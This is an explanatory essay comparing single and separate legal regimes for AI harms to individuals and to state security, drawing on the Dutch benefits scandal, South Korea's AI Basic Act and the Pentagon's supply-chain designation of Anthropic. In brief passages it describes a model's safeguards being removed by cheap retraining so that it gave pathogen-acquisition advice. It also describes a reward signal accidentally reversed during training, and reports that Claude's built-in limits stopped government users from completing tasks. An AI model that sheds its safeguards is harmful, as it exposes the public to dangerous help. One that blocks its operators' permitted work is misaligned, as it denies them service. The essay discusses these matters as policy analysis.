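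Imposing full duties for both individual and state security harms can be burdensome. *Balancing openness and control* (Thibaut, 2026) explains that a company moving Chinese health data, or an AI system built on it, across the border must satisfy the ordinary data transfer rules as well as separate AI rules on matters such as training data, consent and labelling. It may have to deal with the Cyberspace Administration, the health commission, ethics committees and local authorities. Thibaut finds that uncertainty is a defining feature of the system, especially for large firms. Draft reforms published in May 2026 would let ethics committees replace some security approvals for less risky medical research, which would reduce the overlap by removing security review where it adds least.

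Duties can also conflict. Patients need to know quickly that criminals have their records, but an announcement may warn the attackers that investigators have found them. American health privacy rules have a workable answer, which is to delay the notice without cancelling it. A hospital must normally tell patients about a breach within 60 days, but it must wait if a law enforcement official states that the notice would damage national security or impede a criminal investigation. A written request for delay must give an end date, and a spoken one lapses after 30 days.

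### A lead authority with required referral

Legislators can also name one authority to lead and require it to pass on anything that concerns the other regime. The Justice Department's bulk data rule contains a small example. The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States reviews foreign purchases of American companies, some of which give the buyer access to personal data. The Justice Department's rule stops applying to an investment only if the committee takes certain actions on it and explicitly says that the rule no longer applies. Otherwise, both regimes cover the deal, which prevents it from escaping both because each office assumed the other was handling it.

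Congress did not settle another overlap as clearly. An April 2024 law bars data brokers from selling Americans' sensitive data to China, Russia, Iran or North Korea, and the Federal Trade Commission, a consumer protection agency, enforces it. The Justice Department's rule covers many of the same sales, plus two more countries and other kinds of deals. A broker that sold soldiers' health records to a Chinese company could violate both. If neither agency has a duty to refer cases, each can leave the other to pursue the broker.

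In the hospital case, if a data protection authority received complaints from 40 patients and noticed that the attack resembled one on another hospital, a referral duty might require it to tell the cybersecurity agency within a day. The authority would still handle the complaints itself. If the agency later found 12,000 more patients' records for sale, it would have to tell the authority, which could then make sure that the hospital warned those patients. The duty has to run in both directions, because an authority that only receives referrals has no reason to look for the other kind of harm. The duty also depends on staff recognising the significance of what they see, as the FBI and CIA failed to do before September 2001.

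A lead authority must not be the body accused of causing the harm. In the Dutch case, the tax office made the unlawful decisions and held most of the evidence. RTL journalists, not the tax office, brought the scandal to public attention in 2018. A referral duty would have done little for parents unless it sent their complaints to the data protection authority or another body outside the finance ministry.

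The election case leaves the least time to act. A security agency might be best able to find out who made the Slovak recording, especially if a foreign government was involved. But it should not lead the response, because an intelligence service that could order platforms to remove political material two days before a vote would threaten the election. A court or an independent election authority would be a safer choice, and the agency should have to give that body any evidence of forgery within hours.

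## The case for a single regime

Referral duties and lead authorities connect the two regimes when a case concerns both. Some scholars would prefer a single regime because they think harms to individuals and harms to state security both begin with how companies build and release AI.

### Shared causes

In *Systemic Regulation of Artificial Intelligence*, Arbel, Tokson and Lin argue that governments should regulate AI as a technology, from research to release, and not only its uses in areas such as hiring and credit. They open with an experiment that researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology ran on a language model Meta had trained for about $5 million. The model refused to help someone obtain the 1918 influenza virus. The researchers then spent roughly $200 on extra training to remove its safeguards, and it gave step-by-step advice. A rule for employers or hospitals would not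 have addressed this danger, which arose as soon as outsiders could retrain the model.

The same features of AI can lead to both individual and state security harms. Developers cannot fully explain how their models work, and models acquire abilities that nobody planned. Mistakes in training can also go unnoticed. At OpenAI, a coding error reversed the signal that taught a model which answers people preferred. The model learned to produce the answers they liked least, and the researchers, who were asleep, discovered this only when training had finished. Arbel and colleagues therefore propose that officials examine a system's design, goals, training and testing. A company would need a licence before developing a new AI system or using one in a new context, and might have to justify its plans on grounds such as safety, non-discrimination and accuracy.

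Tokson, Arbel and Lin (2024), in *The False Choice in the Debate Over Artificial Intelligence Regulation*, use red teaming as an example of one duty that serves both purposes. Red teamers try to make a model misbehave, which can reveal abusive answers, how easily someone could manipulate the model, and how much dangerous information it holds. They think rules on the ownership and management of AI companies would also serve both purposes, by helping to make powerful companies obey ordinary law and discouraging them from racing to release unsafe models.

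The best reply is that harms with a common cause may still need different tests. Suppose testers put 1,000 hostile requests to a model, and one answer is a workable plan for shutting down an electricity substation. That answer alone may justify delaying the release. Suppose instead that the model gives one older job applicant in 1,000 an unfairly low score. Testers learn almost nothing about age bias from that result, because they can detect such bias only by comparing how the model treats large, matched groups. Whether a difference in scores between the groups is lawful also depends on the job, so no test before release can settle that question.

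Licensing each new use would also be expensive. If officials spent 20 hours on each of Workday's 11,500 customers, they would need 230,000 hours, or a year's full-time work for about 128 people. Licensing Workday once would be much cheaper, but officials would learn little about how each employer used the software.

Arbel and colleagues accept part of this reply, saying that legislatures can also pass specific laws on AI discrimination and on self-improving AI. Their argument therefore supports a common set of duties for developers, with separate laws on top. The "false choice" they reject is between present and future harms, which differs from the division between harms to individuals and harms to the state. For example, criminals are already using AI against critical infrastructure, and some of the discrimination that worries civil rights groups will come from tools that don't exist yet.

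### One coalition or two

Supporters of regulation may be too weak politically to divide their efforts. *AI Regulation's Champions Can Seize Common Ground—or Be Swept Aside* (Arnold and Toner, 2024) describes a feud between "doomers", who fear that AI will cause a catastrophe, and "ethicists", who focus on harms such as surveillance and discrimination. Arnold and Toner argue that the feud helps technology companies, whose lobbyists oppose both groups. A manifesto popular in Silicon Valley lists "existential risk" and "tech ethics" together under the heading "The Enemy".

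Tokson and colleagues add that fear of catastrophe can bring money and attention to AI regulation and win over people who seldom think about privacy or discrimination. Some evidence suggests concern about catastrophe does not compete with concern about immediate harms. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi of the University of Zurich ran survey experiments with more than 10,000 people in the United States and Britain. People who read headlines about catastrophic AI risks became more worried about those risks, but no less worried about immediate harms such as bias.

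Public concern does not guarantee votes, however, and a larger bill also attracts more opponents. Suppose that in a legislature of 100 members, 35 support both frontier rules and hiring rules, 20 support only the frontier rules, 10 support only the hiring rules, and 35 support neither. In separate votes, the frontier rules pass with 55 votes and the hiring rules fail with 45. A combined bill needs 51 votes, so at least 16 of the 30 members who support only one set of rules must vote for both. If they do, job applicants gain protection that would have failed in a separate vote, but if only 15 do, the frontier rules fail along with the hiring rules.

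American experience fits this example fairly well. California, New York and Illinois passed frontier AI laws that did not protect job applicants, while Colorado's separate law for applicants did not survive. A combined bill might have saved Colorado's rules, or it might have caused the frontier laws to fail as well. Legislators could also trade votes across two bills, though either side could break its promise once its own bill had passed.

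A single law does not stop individual protection and state security from competing for priority. The EU's code of practice, for example, put weapons risks ahead of discrimination. A coalition for a combined law would have to stay together while officials wrote the details.

### Duplicate tests and gaps

Arbel and colleagues also warn that passing a law for each risk may be too slow or costly and may leave obvious gaps. China already has some duplication, since a company's risk assessment for important data does not count towards its audit of personal information. But few companies would face both regimes for AI, and the developers that sell both hiring tools and frontier models are among those best able to pay for two sets of tests.

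Gaps are a more serious problem. American frontier laws, for example, would not cover the model in the influenza experiment, because it cost $5 million to train and falls far below their computing threshold. A law on hiring or credit would not cover it either. The EU's combined law would also not classify it as a model with systemic risk unless the Commission designated it, because its training used far less than 10^25 operations. Merging two laws would not close this gap, because it comes from using computing power to measure danger.

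The scholars' broader answer to gaps is that a licensing system could catch harms nobody had predicted. That depends on the reasons for which officials may refuse a licence. If the law lists the reasons, it will miss any harm not on the list. If officials may refuse any system that seems harmful, companies cannot know what to prepare for, much as Chinese companies struggled to tell which of their data was "important". A regulator with that much discretion could also favour whichever goal its minister preferred.

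### When the state is the danger

Security laws often limit people's rights to notice, reasons and a hearing before a judge. Supporters of a single regime therefore fear that officials with separate security powers will escape the checks that protect individuals. The state can also harm people itself, as it did in the Dutch benefits scandal.

Governments can use security arguments to remove protections as well as to impose controls. In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, Abiri (2025) uses the term "Regulation Sacrifice" for the belief that a country must give up safeguards to win a race for AI. Supporters of the 2025 moratorium on state AI laws warned that America would otherwise lose that race to China. Abiri replies that any lead would not last, since the performance gap between American and Chinese systems shrank from 9% to 2% in thirteen months. Abiri also argues that disclosure rules and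 liability help protect a country against cyberattacks and disinformation. That is a reason to keep strong rules on both individual and state security harms, whether in one law or two.

### The Pentagon's designation of Anthropic

Events in 2026 tested the fear about security powers. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California sets out the facts in its *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). In autumn 2025 the Pentagon, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, wanted to put Anthropic's Claude models on a new internal platform. It told Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses". The company dropped most of its restrictions but kept two, on lethal autonomous warfare and on mass surveillance of Americans. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that existing law had not anticipated the surveillance that AI makes possible, and that Claude could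 not yet conduct autonomous warfare reliably.

On 24 February 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, gave Anthropic three days to agree to supply Claude without the restrictions. If it refused, he would either label it a supply-chain risk or use the Defense Production Act to compel it. The label would treat the company as a threat to national security, even though using the Act would treat it as essential. Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth barred defence contractors from doing any business with it. In early March the Pentagon formally designated the company a supply-chain risk under two statutes.

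One of the two statutes, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, shows how a security law can narrow a company's protections. Before excluding a supplier, an agency head must find in writing that the exclusion is necessary for national security and that no milder measure is reasonably available. The supplier normally receives notice and a chance to respond first, but the agency head can delay both if the matter is urgent. The supplier then has 60 days to challenge the exclusion, and only the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, may hear the case. Anthropic could challenge its designation under the other statute in an ordinary federal court in California.

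The courts reached opposite conclusions within a month. On 27 August Judge Rita Lin ruled in California that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for its criticism and denied it a prior hearing. The government's only explanation was a four-page memo, written after two of the three actions it was meant to justify. Officials first claimed that Anthropic could access its models after delivery. That claim was wrong, which left them arguing that they could not trust the company. Lin accepted that the Pentagon could choose its own suppliers, but held that national security was "not a blank check" for punishing critics.

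On 25 September the D.C. Circuit upheld the other designation by two votes to one in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the Pentagon had ample support for its decision. The limits Anthropic builds into Claude had more than once stopped government users from completing tasks. A dispute over whether the contract allowed a current military operation abroad had also left the Pentagon unsure that Claude would work when needed. In the majority's view, the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for refusing an essential contract term, not for its opinions.

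The judges disagreed most about the definition of a supply-chain risk, which covers the danger that someone may "sabotage" a system or "otherwise manipulate" it to deny its use. CCIA, a trade group that joined a brief supporting Anthropic, explains in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the majority required no hostile motive. Judge Karen Henderson, who dissented, thought Congress had meant "nefarious actors" who use deception, and warned that the majority's reading would cover any contractor willing and able to enforce a restriction the Pentagon considered unreasonable. In *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, Frazier (2026) similarly criticises the majority for relying on a dictionary when Congress's own words pointed to different threats.

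That reading could affect individuals as well as suppliers. Suppose a company sells face-recognition software to the military and builds in a block on identifying American protesters. If the Pentagon considered the block unreasonable, it might be able to treat the safeguard as a security risk.

Having two statutes also helped the government. According to MLex's *US government says Anthropic's court win doesn't overturn risk designation* (2026), the government told the appeals court that the designations were distinct actions under different laws, so losing one case did not decide the other. A company with an independent 50% chance of winning each case would have only a 25% chance of removing both labels. Two regimes can therefore protect companies less well than one, even when both concern security.

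On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) quotes Anthropic's argument that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors. The case was still open in mid-November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. On 20 November, Morse (2026) wrote in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the full court would probably agree to a rehearing, because it had reversed rulings in the executive's favour in three major cases since 2018. The designation stands until the full court acts. Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) reported in August that the government was expected to appeal against Lin's ruling.

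The case gives some support to the fear that security powers escape the courts. Judges did examine both designations, and one judge rejected the government's reasons in detail. But Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Fails for Now to Halt US Label as a Supply-Chain Risk* (2026) reports that on 8 April the appeals court refused to suspend the label while it considered the case, even though it thought Anthropic would probably suffer some irreparable harm. The court weighed a private company's financial losses against judicial interference during a military conflict. Americans whom the Pentagon might one day put under surveillance had no formal place in that comparison and were represented only indirectly, through outside briefs such as the one from the American Civil Liberties Union.

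The case is much weaker evidence that a single regime would have helped. The Pentagon used its purchasing powers, which a general AI law would probably leave in place. The EU's combined act exempts national security in Article 2(3), and the American frontier laws exempt lawful federal activity, so neither model would have governed the Pentagon's plans for Claude. A separate security law can also contain better safeguards than the 2018 act. The FRONTIER Act, for example, would require written findings and give developers a hearing within weeks. Anthropic's position also faces a democratic objection, because elected governments rather than private companies normally decide how an army may use its equipment.

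### South Korea's combined law

South Korea has a combined law outside Europe. The National Assembly passed its AI Basic Act almost unanimously in December 2024, and the act took effect on 22 January 2026. It both promotes and regulates the AI industry, and the Ministry of Science and ICT is responsible for most of both jobs. Its strictest duties apply to two groups of systems.

| | High-impact AI | Very large models |
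|---|---|---|
| What it covers | Systems that may seriously affect life, safety or rights in listed areas, including hiring, loans, health care, energy, drinking water and nuclear facilities | Systems trained with at least 10^26 operations that also use the most advanced technology and could widely affect life, safety or rights |
| Main duties | A risk management plan, explanations where technically feasible, user protection, human oversight and records | Identify and reduce risks throughout the system's life, monitor safety incidents and report the results to the ministry |

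Like the EU's high-risk tier, the high-impact category covers both hiring software and software that runs essential services. A company must judge for itself whether its system is high-impact, and it can ask the ministry to confirm. The company need only make an effort to assess the system's effects on fundamental rights. The rules for very large models had no immediate effect because, as officials acknowledged when the act began, no existing model met all the conditions.

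Job applicants gain little from the act. Korean civil society groups complained that it protects "users", a term that includes the hospitals, banks and employers that buy AI, more than the people those organisations judge. Applicants rejected by a fully automated system have firmer rights under a separate statute, the Personal Information Protection Act, which since March 2024 has let people demand an explanation of such decisions and, in some cases, refuse them.

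The act's largest fine is 30 million won (about $20,000), one-fiftieth of the largest fine in California's frontier law. The ministry also promised not to impose fines for at least the first year. South Korea's combined law imposes light duties for both kinds of harm, so it does not clearly sacrifice protection against one for protection against the other. Those light duties and the law's support for industry probably helped it pass so easily, which suggests that a broad coalition may not produce a strong law. Like the EU's act, South Korea's law exempts AI used only for defence or national security.

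### Designs in between

Legislators could pass a single law with a separate chapter and enforcer for each type of harm. The chapter on individual harms would give applicants notice, explanations and a way to seek compensation, while the chapter on state security harms would require confidential testing before release. A common section would define terms and require the two enforcers to refer cases to each other. The EU's AI Act partly follows this design, although the AI Office now supervises some systems in both categories. Legislators can reopen every chapter of a single law at once, as the EU did in 2026, but they could reduce that risk by giving each chapter its own budget and start date.

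Legislators could instead pass separate laws that rely on the same testing and reporting services. Arnold and Toner do not propose a single statute, but most of the measures they recommend would suit this design. They want governments to fund better ways of measuring AI risks, because companies can now choose the test results that make them look best. They also want an official system for tracking AI incidents, and independent auditors under a public supervisor, like the board that oversees the auditors of American listed companies.

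A developer would submit a model once to a shared laboratory. One team would compare the model's scores for thousands of matched CVs, and another would test whether it could help shut down a power grid. The laboratory would send the first set of results to the equality regulator, which could publish them, and the second to security officials. After release, the developer would report any incident to both regulators on one form, by the earlier of their two deadlines. This would remove most of the duplication without making one regulator responsible for both goals.

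The law would need to reserve some of the laboratory's capacity for each kind of test and limit what security officials could classify. If they could classify everything the laboratory produced, applicants might never see evidence of bias. Legislators could make results public by default and require officials to justify each exception to a judge.

Neither design protects people from the government's own use of AI unless legislators also write rules for that. Chen Kun's plan for China includes a separate statute on public-sector use of AI, and other countries could adopt the idea however they divide the rest of their laws. In the Anthropic dispute, the company tried to secure by contract a limit that Congress could have set by statute. If Congress banned the mass surveillance of Americans with AI, the ban would bind every supplier and agency, and a contract for "all lawful uses" would exclude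 such surveillance.
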